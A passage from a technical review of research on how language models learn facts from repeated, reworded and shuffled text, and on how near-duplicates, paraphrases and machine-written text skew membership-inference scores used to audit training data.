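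They trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on the biographies alone. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people ("What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?") to teach it to answer such questions. Finally, they tested it on questions about the other half, whose biographies were in its training data but about whom it had seen no questions. They counted only exact answers as correct.

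The conditions differed in how many versions of each biography the model trained on. The amount of training was the same, so a single version appeared about 540 times, while each of five versions appeared about 108 times.

| Biographies in training | Correct answers about people whose questions were not in training |
|---|---|
| One version per person | 9.7% |
| One version per person, sentences in random order | 4.4% |
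| With translation into French | about 40% |
| Five rewordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five rewordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

The model trained on one version of each person's biography had memorized its training data. Given a biography, it predicted the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time. After fine-tuning, it also gave nearly perfect answers about the people whose questions it had trained on, so it had learned the task, but it couldn't answer questions about anyone else. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, failed in the same way, as did every fine-tuning method tested.

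Even 9.7% flatters it. The model got the birth date right a third of the time, probably because that fact always comes straight after the name, and did poorly on the other five. (For the city of work, always answering "New York" would be right 13.7% of the time.)

Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing their wording. Deduplication can miss shuffled copies, because they share most of their n-grams with the original but not enough to count as duplicates. A biography has about 73 tokens, which makes 69 5-grams, and about 20 of these cross from one sentence into the next. If shuffling replaces all 20, the Jaccard similarity of the two versions is 49/89, or 0.55, and a developer who deduplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.8 would keep both.

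### What rewording changes inside the model

Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for where the model stores each fact. The model represents each position in a text as a list of 768 numbers. They froze the trained model and fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact from the numbers at one position. Along with the probe, they fitted a small adjustment to the model's input layer. They did this at six positions in the biography, one just before each fact.

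In the model with one version per person, the probe predicted the employer correctly about 2% of the time, little better than guessing, at every point before the sentence about the employer. Immediately before the employer's name, its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently attached the employer to the text leading up to it, along the lines of "born on October 2, 1996, studied at MIT, therefore works at Meta". That works well for reciting a biography, but a question that gives only the person's name leaves out the text the model needs to recall the employer.

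With five reworded and reordered versions of each biography, the probe was nearly 100% accurate for all six facts before the biography had stated any of them, when the model had read little more than the name. This is probably because the text before each fact varies between versions and only the name stays the same, so linking the facts to the name is the best way to predict them. Fine-tuning enabled models to answer questions in the conditions where a second probe, given only the name, could recover the facts, but not in the others.

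### How a single version can be enough

In one variant, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions into pretraining instead of adding them afterwards. The model trained on one version of each person's biography and on questions about half of the people. It then correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, or 77.7% when the biographies were more natural ones written by a language model.

They compare this to studying for the exam. The model first learned the answers for people who had questions about them in the training text, then connected those answers to their biographies, and only later applied the skill to everyone else. This also took many questions, which outnumbered biographies four to one in the training text. Questions make up a far smaller share of real pretraining data, though it does contain many pages of questions and answers.

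Other people's biographies can have the same effect. Allen-Zhu and Li added five reworded and reordered biographies for each of another 100,000 people, whom they call celebrities. They kept one biography for each of the original people and fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the extra text apparently has to resemble the target.

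This suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a model learns to recite a text when its training data repeats one wording, but learns to use the content when the wording and order vary. Even so, finding only one version of a hazardous text in the data shouldn't reassure a developer much. If the data also contains many texts of the same kind in several versions each, the model may learn from them how to store this one in a usable form.

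### Larger models and real documents

A small model trained on template sentences differs greatly from a frontier model trained on the web. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to the frontier case in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, using models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and 36 real documents. The documents are computer science papers, US court opinions and medical case reports, all newer than the models' training data. For each document, they had a language model write close paraphrases and "auxiliary views", which retell the document as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a page of questions and answers.

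In the study's most realistic run, researchers resumed pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model with its original settings and added the documents to 100 consecutive updates. Every condition had the same number of tokens about the documents.

| Added to training | Multiple-choice questions on stated facts | Multiple-choice questions needing inference | Log-probability of the document's own phrases |
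|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.3 |
| Original documents, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.0 |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.3 |
| Originals, paraphrases and retellings | 40.3% | 49.2% | −9.6 |
| Retellings only | 42.3% | 50.9% | −12.0 |

The bottom row matters most for anyone excluding documents. That model trained on retellings and never on the originals, yet it answered questions about the originals better than the model trained only on them. It was worse only at predicting the originals' exact phrases (a log-probability closer to zero means a more probable phrase). The contrast between recitation and extraction therefore also appears with natural text, in a model more than 50 times the size of Allen-Zhu and Li's. The gains are modest, at most 8 points on stated facts, but they came from only 100 updates. The retellings also contained the answers'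 wording less often than the originals did, so the model wasn't just matching phrases.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues found something similar with their invented events. They trained some models on structured fact sheets about the events and others on news stories, blog posts and other documents. The models trained on fact sheets memorized them almost perfectly but improved least on questions about the events. This evidence is weaker than Lee and colleagues' for two reasons. There were far fewer fact sheets than documents, so each sheet was repeated more often in training, and training on the documents also raised scores on questions about events that weren't in the models' training data.

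Developers have started to act on the idea. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report, cites Allen-Zhu and Li's work as its motivation. In short training runs, repeated texts with added questions gave a gain of 3.2% on facts, and adding rewrites raised the gain to 6.9%. Longer runs on a much larger mixture did not bring the improvement the developers expected. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) takes the finding as given and uses 200 to 300 short documents per invented entity in each language.

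### Where the newer results differ

Close paraphrasing is less reliable than the invented biographies suggest. In the run above, nine paraphrases made almost no difference. Lee and colleagues attribute this to batch size, the amount of text behind each update. With small batches, models of 7 billion parameters or more began to overfit after about 20 repetitions of the original, and paraphrases delayed this. Large batches mix in enough other text to prevent the overfitting without paraphrases. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 sequences, while a 2024 study that found paraphrases harmful used 2,048. Developers pretrain large models with large batches, so a blog post that explains a paper is probably a greater concern for them than a sentence-by-sentence rewording.

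Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, disagree more directly with the claim that fine-tuning can't make memorized facts usable. They made models memorize invented pairs of names, such as a person and their mother, joined by a meaningless symbol. After 20 passes, a 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly answered 36% of ordinary questions about the pairs. They then fine-tuned it for one pass on 50 of the 100 pairs for each relation, using a single question wording, and accuracy rose to 76%. Seven other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, also improved.

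The ordinary pretraining these models had already gone through may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Allen-Zhu and Li cite a confirmation of their result on a pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The layout of the facts seems more important. In Wu and colleagues' data, only one symbol separates the name from the fact, so there is no intervening text for the model to attach the fact to. The birth dates, which came right after the name in the biographies, were also the easiest facts to extract. Real documents rarely put every fact next to the name of its subject, so rote-learned documents are probably harder to make usable than rote-learned pairs.

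The gap between storing and answering persists in much larger models. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 of them on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could supply 95% to 98% of the facts when given the source text that preceded them. But when the models answered without thinking (writing out intermediate steps first), they failed the four-question test on a quarter to a third of the facts. Unlike in the biography experiment, wording didn't cause the failures, since questions close to the source text were no easier than freely worded ones. The models did worse on reversed questions and rare facts. For pages in the bottom fifth by page views, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts but could directly recall only 63.3% of those. For the top fifth, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%.

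Obscure hazardous documents are presumably more like the rarely viewed pages, and a tester could easily conclude that a model lacks their content when it has only failed to recall it. A test for hazardous knowledge should let the model think, because thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models with built-in thinking had failed to recall directly. The test should also include multiple-choice questions, because models recognized the answers to reversed questions in that format when they couldn't produce them unaided.

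A model that can answer questions about a fact may still be poor at applying it. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 40,000 documents per false fact, varying only the documents' diversity, from paraphrases of one description to many different kinds of document. Models answered direct questions well even after training on paraphrases, and diversity made little difference. But more diverse documents made models much better at using the fact in indirectly related tasks. A hazardous document is therefore hardest for a developer to deal with when people have explained its content in many settings. The model is then most likely to be able to use the content, but the varied wording that helps it do so also keeps the original document's membership score low.

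## How near-duplicates raise the membership score of an excluded document

Copies with small changes raise a document's membership score much more than varied retellings do, even if the developer has deleted every exact copy of the original. A membership test can therefore indicate that a document was in the training data when the developer had excluded it.

### What an altered copy is worth

In *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Nature Communications, January 2026), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye measured how much an altered copy of a text adds to a model's memory of the original. They use "mosaic memory" to mean a model's ability to memorize a text by piecing it together from similar ones.

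Researchers had a language model, Llama 2 7B, write 200 test passages of exactly 100 tokens each. They flipped a coin to decide whether each passage would go into the training data ten times, once unchanged and nine times with alterations, or be left out along with all its altered copies. They scattered the ten versions of each included passage through one of 100 public-domain books, which totaled 8.8 million tokens. They then continued pretraining an already pretrained model for one pass over the books. To score the 200 unaltered passages, they divided the trained model's loss by Llama 2's, and then computed the AUC.

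The AUC alone doesn't show how much the altered copies contributed, because a larger model or a higher learning rate raises it for any text. The researchers therefore also trained models on one to ten exact copies of each passage and recorded the AUC for each number of copies. They then interpolated between whole numbers to find how many exact copies, $\nu$, would give the same AUC as the altered set.

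In one run with GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, they replaced ten of the 100 tokens in each altered copy. The AUC matched that of 6.36 exact copies. The unchanged passage accounts for one of these, so the nine altered copies were together worth 5.36:

$$\rho = \frac{\nu - 1}{10 - 1} = \frac{5.36}{9} \approx 0.60$$

This number, ρ, is called the exact duplicate equivalent. A copy with ρ = 1 adds as much to memorization as an exact copy, and a copy with ρ = 0 adds nothing. The values below are averages over five runs with GPT-Neo 1.3B.

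| Tokens replaced, out of 100 | AUC | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.964 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.923 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.751 | 0.19 |
| 75 | 0.676 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.612 | 0 |

The last row shows the effect of the single unchanged copy, since the other nine have nothing left in common with it.

Google's Gemma 2B, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B gave results similar to GPT-Neo's. Across the four models, ρ was between 0.60 and 0.65 with ten tokens replaced, and between 0.13 and 0.19 with fifty. Two copies with ten tokens replaced therefore add more than one exact copy does. The choice of membership score also had little effect on ρ. With twenty tokens replaced, three scores gave values between 0.452 and 0.455, although their AUCs ranged from 0.84 to 0.88.

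Altered copies also make a passage easier to extract. Shilov and colleagues gave GPT-Neo 2.7B the first half of each passage and compared its continuation with the real second half using BLEU, which measures overlap from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.31 after training on ten exact copies and 0.06 after one. When nine of the ten copies had ten tokens replaced, the average was 0.17.

### Inserted and shuffled tokens

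Models cope well with irrelevant tokens in the middle of a passage. When Shilov and colleagues cut the passages into runs of 20 tokens and put one random token between runs, ρ was 0.83. With ten random tokens between runs, it was 0.70. When they scattered the runs across the books, so that the model was unlikely to see two of them together, ρ was 0.48, so some of the effect comes from learning each run separately. The rest seems to come from connecting the runs across the random tokens. They suspect that the model learns to pay little attention to those tokens, but they have not tested this.

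Changing the order of tokens lowers ρ more. Reversing the relative order of 10% of token pairs reduced it to about 0.53. Copies that kept runs of ten tokens intact but reversed half of all pairs still had a ρ of 0.44, compared with 0.31 when the same runs were scattered.

One variant is especially hard to filter out by matching n-grams. It was made by deleting twenty tokens at even intervals, which left no more than four original tokens in a row, and ρ was still 0.38. Such a copy may share no 5-gram with the original, so even the strictest deletion rule in the retraining experiment described earlier could miss it.

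### Why paraphrases add little

Shilov and colleagues call this memory "predominantly syntactic", meaning that it depends much more on shared tokens than on shared meaning. With ten tokens replaced, ρ was 0.65 if the new tokens fitted the sentence and 0.54 if they were random. With fifteen fitting replacements, ρ fell to 0.52, slightly below the value for ten random ones. The results were similar for nearly nonsensical test passages, which had little meaning to remember.

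They then had three language models paraphrase the passages, and used nine paraphrases in place of the nine altered copies. The bottom two rows of the table show copies with random replacements, for comparison.

| Altered copies | Tokens shared with the original | 4-grams shared with the original | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases by Llama 3 8B | 37 | 8 | 0.13 |
| Paraphrases by Mistral 7B | 56 | 16 | 0.21 |
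| Paraphrases by GPT-4o | 73 | 29 | 0.34 |
| 20 random tokens | 90 | 42 | 0.34 |
| 25 random tokens | 88 | 33 | 0.29 |

Paraphrases that kept more of the original wording raised the membership score more. GPT-4o's paraphrases kept nearly three quarters of the tokens, so many of them were closer to light edits than to retellings. Imperial College London, where the authors work, announced the study in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026). Ntumba writes that "partially modified or reworded" text can contribute nearly as much as exact copies. This is true of lightly modified text, but reworded text in this study contributed at most a third as much as an exact copy.

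Token overlap doesn't fully explain the differences in ρ, though. GPT-4o's paraphrases shared fewer tokens and 4-grams with the originals than the copies with 25 random tokens did, yet had a slightly higher ρ. Perhaps preserving the meaning raises ρ a little, or random tokens lower it in some way besides reducing overlap. Overlap also varied widely among the paraphrases, so a few near-copies may account for much of their effect.

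The authors don't rule out some memory for meaning, and they warn that the balance between meaning and wording may differ in larger models trained from scratch. They tested models with at most 2.7 billion parameters, and they continued the pretraining of existing models rather than starting from scratch. The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, had slightly higher values of ρ than the larger ones, so small models might rely more on surface wording. But the 1.3- and 2.7-billion-parameter models had about equal values, so the results show no clear trend to extrapolate to a frontier model.

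In the rye cracker example, the repost with one corrected typo should therefore raise the blog page's score almost as much as an exact copy would. The newspaper column should raise it far less, although it gives the same quantities, time and temperature.

### When only altered copies remain

If a developer deletes the cracker page and every exact copy, but twenty copies with half their tokens wrong remain in the training data, those copies are equivalent to 20 × 0.19 = 3.8 exact copies at ρ = 0.19. Interpolating in the GPT-Neo results gives an AUC of about 0.81 for 3.8 exact copies, compared with 0.61 for one. The deleted page would look more like a member than a page the developer had trained on once.

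This calculation extrapolates from the experiments by Shilov and colleagues. Their training data always contained the unaltered passage once, so they measured how much altered copies add to an exact one, while the calculation applies ρ to a document that is absent. They also used nine altered copies throughout, so nobody has checked whether twenty add up in the same way.

Yiyong Liu and colleagues tested what happens when the document itself is absent. They took 200 passages from CC-News, a collection of news articles that contains near-duplicates because many outlets run the same story. They used another 100 passages without near-duplicates as controls. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open model, 64 times with the near-duplicates in the training data and 64 times without them, deciding at random each time whether to include the exact passage.

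An auditor can use the models trained without near-duplicates to learn how each passage scores when it is present and when it is absent. The auditor then sets a threshold for each passage that it should pass only 1% of the time when absent. With near-duplicates in the training data, absent passages passed 99.7% of the time. A single threshold for all passages would have wrongly flagged 61% of them. The controls showed no such increase, with only 1.2% false positives at a looser threshold with a nominal false positive rate of 5%.

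The score still contained information, but mostly about the near-duplicates. When the exact passage was absent, the score distinguished models trained with near-duplicates from models trained without them with an AUC of 0.98. It detected the exact passage with an AUC of 0.87 without near-duplicates and 0.75 with them. The outcome was similar in a second experiment with GPT-2 and Wikipedia passages, where near-duplicates raised the share of absent passages flagged by the auditor from 1.4% to 81%.

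Paraphrases again had a much smaller effect. When paraphrases that shared almost no 5-grams with the original replaced the news duplicates, the membership test wrongly flagged 10% of absent passages at a threshold meant to allow 5%. This supports the view that the score responds mainly to wording, but that may be true only for light training. After several training passes over another set of short news items, paraphrases alone shifted the scores enough to give an AUC of 0.89.

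The 99.7% is not an estimate for a frontier model. Fine-tuning on a few thousand passages leaves a far deeper trace than pretraining on trillions of tokens, and without near-duplicates the auditor's test was almost perfect for each passage, which no test of pretraining data comes close to. The experiment does confirm that near-duplicates can produce a member-like score on their own. (For Cooper and colleagues, who count near-duplicates within a small tolerance as members, some of these verdicts would be correct.)

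### How many near-duplicates survive deduplication

To see how often this might happen, Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a public training dataset of 627 billion tokens. Its makers had already removed documents with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8 on 13-grams, which cut the data by almost half. But document-level deduplication doesn't remove a passage that appears in otherwise different documents.

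The researchers picked 100 sequences of 100 tokens that each occurred about 1,000 times in the dataset. They slid a window over 5% of the data, counted every sequence within 50 token edits of a chosen one, and scaled the counts up to the full dataset. (The article's main text describes the edits as single characters, but according to its methods section they are tokens.) On average, a chosen sequence had about 4,000 near-duplicates within 14 edits, in addition to its 1,000 exact copies. Within 50 edits, there were more than 25,000 sequences in all. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia's articles on French villages. Others were book excerpts, or software licences with small differences in formatting.

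These natural near-duplicates have much the same effect as the artificial ones. When GPT-Neo was trained on some of them, ρ was 0.71 for those within 10 edits and 0.32 for those 41 to 50 edits away. If each of the 4,000 closest had a ρ of only 0.6 and their effects simply added up, they would contribute as much as 2,400 exact copies, well over twice what the real exact copies contribute.

Some developers also deduplicate within documents, usually by removing any run of 50 tokens that occurs more than once. Shilov and colleagues estimated the effect by discarding every near-duplicate that shared a 50-token run with its target. About 2,500 near-duplicates per sequence remained within 20 edits of the target, and 6,000 within 30. At those distances ρ is still above 0.3. Removing repeated runs of 20 tokens would catch more, but it would also remove a lot of useful text and still leave thousands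 of near-duplicates between 20 and 50 edits away.

Deduplication can make the auditor's problem slightly worse because it removes exact copies and leaves altered ones. Yiyong Liu and colleagues deduplicated the data at a similarity threshold of 0.8 and fine-tuned the model again. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the auditor wrongly flagged 92% of absent passages whose closest remaining near-duplicate had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, and 99% of those whose closest had a similarity of 0.7 to 0.8.

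All these counts are for popular text. Shilov and colleagues chose sequences with many exact copies because they expected those to have many near-duplicates too, and they say they would not expect the same of a random sequence. Popular text is common, since more than 700,000 sequences in SlimPajama occur at least 1,000 times, but that is little evidence about any one document. The rarest sequences in their search had about 100 exact copies. Including near-duplicates within 20 edits raised the total for those sequences to about 1,000.

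In *Mosaic Memory*, an early version of the work, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) looked at a broader group, all sequences that occur more than once in the Pile. Almost 30% had a near-duplicate within four token replacements. A hazardous paper that stayed on one server may have none, and its score would then be unaffected. The documents at risk of a false accusation are the notorious ones that people have quoted, reposted and scanned for years, which are also the ones a developer is most likely to put on an exclusion list.

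### How an honest developer comes to look guilty

In a test of a single document, an auditor usually sets the threshold by scoring texts that the model has certainly never trained on, such as new or unpublished ones. Nobody has copied those texts, so the threshold reflects how an absent document scores when its near-duplicates are absent too. If the developer removed the cracker page but missed its reposts, the reposts will raise the page's score in a way the threshold doesn't account for.

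Comparing against a reference model doesn't reliably correct for near-duplicates. If the reference model trained on the same reposts, the comparison would help keep an honest developer from being wrongly flagged, but it would also make it harder to detect a developer who had trained on the original page. If the reference model is older than the reposts, the ratio of the two models' scores will suggest membership whether or not the developer used the original.

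In principle, the auditor could train reference models on the near-duplicates but not on the document. Yiyong Liu and colleagues tried this with passages that had eight near-duplicates each, again aiming for a false positive rate of 5%.

| Near-duplicates the auditor knew of, out of eight | Absent passages wrongly flagged | Real members detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 99% |
| 2 | 19% | 84% |
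| 4 | 6% | 56% |
| 8 | 5% | 50% |

Knowing half of the copies was nearly enough. But an outsider rarely knows what fraction of the copies they have found, and almost no one can train a fresh set of reference models at the scale of a frontier model. The other option is to raise the threshold to allow for the worst case. Doing so reduced false positives from 88% to 5%, but it also reduced the detection of members without near-duplicates from 34% to zero.

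Dataset inference has the same weakness, though it is less visible. Maini and colleagues want the held-out set to be both strictly private and matched to the suspect texts, but these requirements conflict. An author's unpublished drafts may match the published chapters perfectly in subject and style, but readers have quoted and reposted only the chapters. If the developer excluded the chapters but trained on the quotations, the chapters would still score higher than the drafts on average.

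Combining many documents magnifies a small error of this kind. Suppose that stray copies raise the average score of 500 suspect documents by a fifth of a standard deviation. For one document that is almost invisible, since an AUC based on it would be about 0.56. A t-test against 500 uncopied documents gives

$$t = 0.2\times\sqrt{\frac{500}{2}} \approx 3.2$$

and a p-value below 0.002. An auditor would report strong evidence of training on a collection that the developer had removed in full. Someone could also do this on purpose. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* warns that authors could deliberately supply mismatched held-out text in order to accuse a developer falsely.

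### Weaker effects in pretrained models

The size of the effect after ordinary pretraining is much less certain. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, whose training data is public and searchable, so exact copies of any sentence could be counted. The members were sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six well-known novels. Most of the non-members were sentences of the same kind with one word changed, and none of them occurred in the training data.

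For OLMo 2 1B, the AUC of the plain loss score fell from 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies to 0.59 for those with 10 to 99 and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999. The score worked well only for a dozen famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies, where the AUC was 0.83, and their fame may have made them easy to predict in other ways. The AUC also depends on the comparison sentences, since it rose to 0.94 when the same lines were compared with newly written modern sentences instead of edited ones.

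In a second design, Nik Khah compared each sentence only with itself, running 747 sentences through a model from each family to check whether the family whose data contained more copies also had the lower loss. There was a very slight tendency in that direction, with a rank correlation of −0.08 between the difference in copies and the difference in loss for the 7-billion-parameter models. On this evidence, twenty altered copies in a real training set would barely change a loss score.

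That seems to conflict with the insertion experiment by Banaei and colleagues, in which a few extra copies made scientific papers much easier to detect. But they scored whole documents with a nearly perfect reference model, while Nik Khah scored single sentences, mostly by loss alone. Nik Khah also acknowledges that the copy counts leave out near-duplicates. A sentence with three exact copies may have hundreds more with different punctuation, which would blur any relationship between copies and loss. Near-duplicates probably matter most for the best-equipped auditors, because a test that cannot detect eight exact copies won't detect eight altered ones either.

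In 2024, Duan and colleagues measured how many of the 7-grams in texts held out from the Pile also occurred in its training portion. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia articles, 39.3% for arXiv papers, and 76.9% for computer code. When they kept only held-out texts with an overlap of at most 20%, the loss score's AUC on a 12-billion-parameter model rose from 0.516 to 0.666 for Wikipedia and from 0.506 to 0.780 for biomedical papers. Ordinary non-members therefore have scores closer to those of members than low-overlap non-members do. They caution that this selection also picks out unusual texts, so some of the gain probably has nothing to do with overlap.

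Duan and colleagues also found that a near-duplicate can cause the opposite error. They replaced a single token in each member with a random one and scored the altered versions. At a threshold that 10% of real non-members passed, fewer than 1% of the altered members did. This is consistent with the results of Shilov and colleagues, who altered the copies in the training data and scored a clean passage. Duan and colleagues scored altered texts on existing models that had trained on the clean versions, and a model gives a random word in the middle of a sentence a very low probability. So an auditor with a bad scan of the cracker page could clear a developer who trained on the original.

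### Text written by a machine

A document can also have a member-like score when no copies of it exist. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, tested GPT-Neo 2.7B on Wikipedia articles from its training data and on articles it had not trained on. The loss score had an AUC of 0.66. They then replaced each non-member with text that another model generated from the article's first 30 tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC fell to 0.20, so the machine-written texts usually scored as more member-like than the real members. With GPT-3.5, it was 0.39.

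The likely reason is that a language model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, and other models tend to assign high probability to the same tokens. The text therefore has low loss under those models, which a membership test counts as evidence that the text was in their training data.

Naseh and Mireshghallah name one exception among the five scores they tried, the loss divided by the compressed size of the text. Their figures suggest that the score using a reference model is a second exception. Its AUC stayed above 0.5 for text by Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5, though it fell to 0.06 on Wikipedia continuations that GPT-Neo had written itself. Style still affects both scores. On Wikipedia, the compression score separated members from Llama 2's text with an AUC of 0.96, but from human-written non-members with an AUC of only 0.62, so it apparently rates machine-written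 text as unusually unlike member text.

Better scores may not remove the problem. In *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025) prove that the same statistic is asymptotically best for finding both members and machine-written text. Of the methods they compared, a detector of machine-written text performed best at both tasks. If the baker had asked a chatbot to tidy up the cracker recipe before posting it, a tester using loss alone might conclude that a model had trained on the page, even if the developer had removed every copy and near-duplicate.

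Machine-written text also causes problems in the held-out set. Some versions of dataset inference use a language model to generate held-out documents because matched real ones are scarce. Zarzecki and colleagues found that, on collections the size of a typical benchmark, the method's outcome depended mostly on the mismatch between real and generated text, and much less on what the model being tested had memorized.

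## How paraphrased text is learned while the membership score stays low

A model can learn a document's content by training on paraphrases of it, while the document's own membership score hardly rises. This can happen without bad faith from the developer, since journalists, textbook authors and forum users paraphrase documents all the time. Near-duplicates can cause the opposite error, by making an excluded document look like a member.

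The low score is correct if only verbatim copies count as members, but it is a false negative if the auditor wanted to know whether the training data contained the document's content in any wording.

### One sentence in two wordings

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) trained models on passages about invented events. In one passage, Mars "underwent significant political reform under Zorgon's leadership", and in a paraphrase it "experienced substantial political transformation during Zorgon's leadership".

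Suppose a model trains on one of these sentences, and an auditor then scores the first. The table shows how much the log-probability of each word in the first sentence might rise. The figures are made up for illustration, and each word counts as one token.

| Word in the original | Word in the paraphrase | Gain after training on the original | Gain after training on the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
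| Mars | Mars | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| underwent | experienced | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| significant | substantial | 0.3 | 0 |
| political | political | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| reform | transformation | 0.3 | 0 |
| under | during | 0.3 | 0 |
| Zorgon's | Zorgon's | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| leadership | leadership | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Average** | | **0.30** | **0.10** |

Both models have learned equally well who led the reform. But a loss score averages over every token, so training on the paraphrase raises it only a third as much as training on the original text. "Underwent" even becomes less likely, because the model now assigns a higher probability to "experienced" after "Mars", and the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one.

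Chang and colleagues measured how well a model learns a fact from identical or paraphrased text. They resumed pretraining a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and inserted each passage ten times, 100 updates apart, either verbatim or paraphrased. They tracked the log-probability of the phrase stating the fact, such as "Zorgon's leadership", which jumped after each insertion and then fell part of the way back. Training on identical copies raised it more when the phrase followed the original wording than when it followed a reworded version, a gap that almost disappeared with paraphrases. Identical copies produced bigger jumps but faster forgetting, and by update 2,000 the two methods had brought the phrase to a similar log-probability.

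They didn't track the other words in the sentence, so the middle rows of the table are only illustrative. The average of 0.10 is at least plausible, because Shilov and colleagues found that a paraphrase raises a membership score by between an eighth and a third as much as an exact copy does.

### Fine-tuning on paraphrases

Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*. They took texts from five sources (arXiv, Wikipedia, PubMed, Hacker News and general web pages) and had three language models each paraphrase the whole set. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B for three passes on either the originals or the paraphrases, and scored the original wording with nine membership inference methods. The results for paraphrases are averages over three separately fine-tuned models.

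They used both full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the model's weights, and low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which freezes those weights and trains a small number of additional ones. LoRA takes less computing power and usually leaves a fainter trace of the training data.

One of the nine methods uses only a text's vocabulary, to check whether members and non-members can be told apart without the model. Its AUC was between 0.50 and 0.53, so the two groups differ little in vocabulary. The averages below exclude this method. The strongest method was the ratio score, which compares the model's loss with a reference model's. Each range covers the five sources.

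| Fine-tuning | Training text | Average AUC | AUC of the ratio score | Texts the ratio score flags at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank | Originals | 0.66–0.69 | 0.84–0.92 | 12–20% |
| Low-rank | Paraphrases | 0.56–0.60 | 0.67–0.75 | 3–8% |
| Full | Originals | 0.96–0.97 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Full | Paraphrases | 0.79–0.86 | 0.97–1.00 | 75–97% |

Under low-rank fine-tuning, paraphrasing cut the average AUC from about 0.68 to about 0.58. The ratio score lost nearly half its advantage over guessing and missed, on average, 94 of every 100 texts that the model had trained on in paraphrased form.

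A method called Min-K% averages over only the least probable tokens in a text. It was the weakest of the methods that use the model even on the originals, with an average AUC of 0.56, and it fell to 0.53 on the paraphrases. It might have been expected to do better, because the least probable tokens often include names and numbers, which a good paraphrase keeps.

Full fine-tuning gave a very different result. The paper's discussion reports a remaining AUC of 0.7 to 0.8, but the results in its appendix, shown in the table, are higher. With the ratio score, an auditor would have caught most of the paraphrased texts while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others. Some of that signal may come from original text kept in the rewritten documents, such as headings and citations.

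In the reverse test, Ertan and colleagues deleted names, numbers and dates from the original texts and left the remaining wording alone. After full fine-tuning on these versions, the average AUC was 0.91 to 0.95, barely lower than for the complete originals. A document can therefore score like a member even when the model was trained on a version without its most specific facts. For someone worried about hazardous content, wrongly concluding from such a score that the model learned those facts is nearly as serious a problem as the false negatives.

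The increase in score from training on a paraphrase seems to depend heavily on how intensively the model trained on it, as Yiyong Liu and colleagues also found. Pretraining leaves a weaker trace than fine-tuning, so the low-rank results are probably the better guide to pretraining, though even they may overstate what an auditor could detect.

At that point, though, the test often misses exact copies too. Banaei and colleagues raised their detection rate from 3.8% to 31.4% by adjusting the score token by token and setting a separate threshold for each source, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. The adjusted test still misses most documents inserted once. If an exact copy usually goes undetected, an auditor can't tell from a low score whether the model trained on the document, on a paraphrase, or on neither. Banaei and colleagues also searched the earlier training data for runs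 of 40 or more words from the documents they planned to insert, but they acknowledge that the search may have missed heavily paraphrased versions.

### Did the models learn the content?

A low membership score matters much less if the model also learned nothing, but Ertan and colleagues argue that their models kept the knowledge. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 325 questions for each source, and three language models graded the answers from 0 to 100. The untrained base model scored 47.8, the model trained on the originals 49.5, and the model trained on the paraphrases 52.8.

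These grades are weak evidence. Training on the originals raised the grade by only 1.7 points, so either the model learned little or the questions didn't measure what it had learned. The small gain is partly due to the questions. The largest group, with 100 questions, tests whether a model recognizes a source's subjects and style, such as which field an arXiv paper belongs to. The instructions for writing questions also discouraged relying on names and exact values, which often make a document dangerous.

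Ertan and colleagues trained another model on paraphrases without names, numbers and dates, and its result shows the weakness more clearly. It scored 49.1, almost the same as the model trained on the complete originals, but a test of factual knowledge should give those two models different scores.

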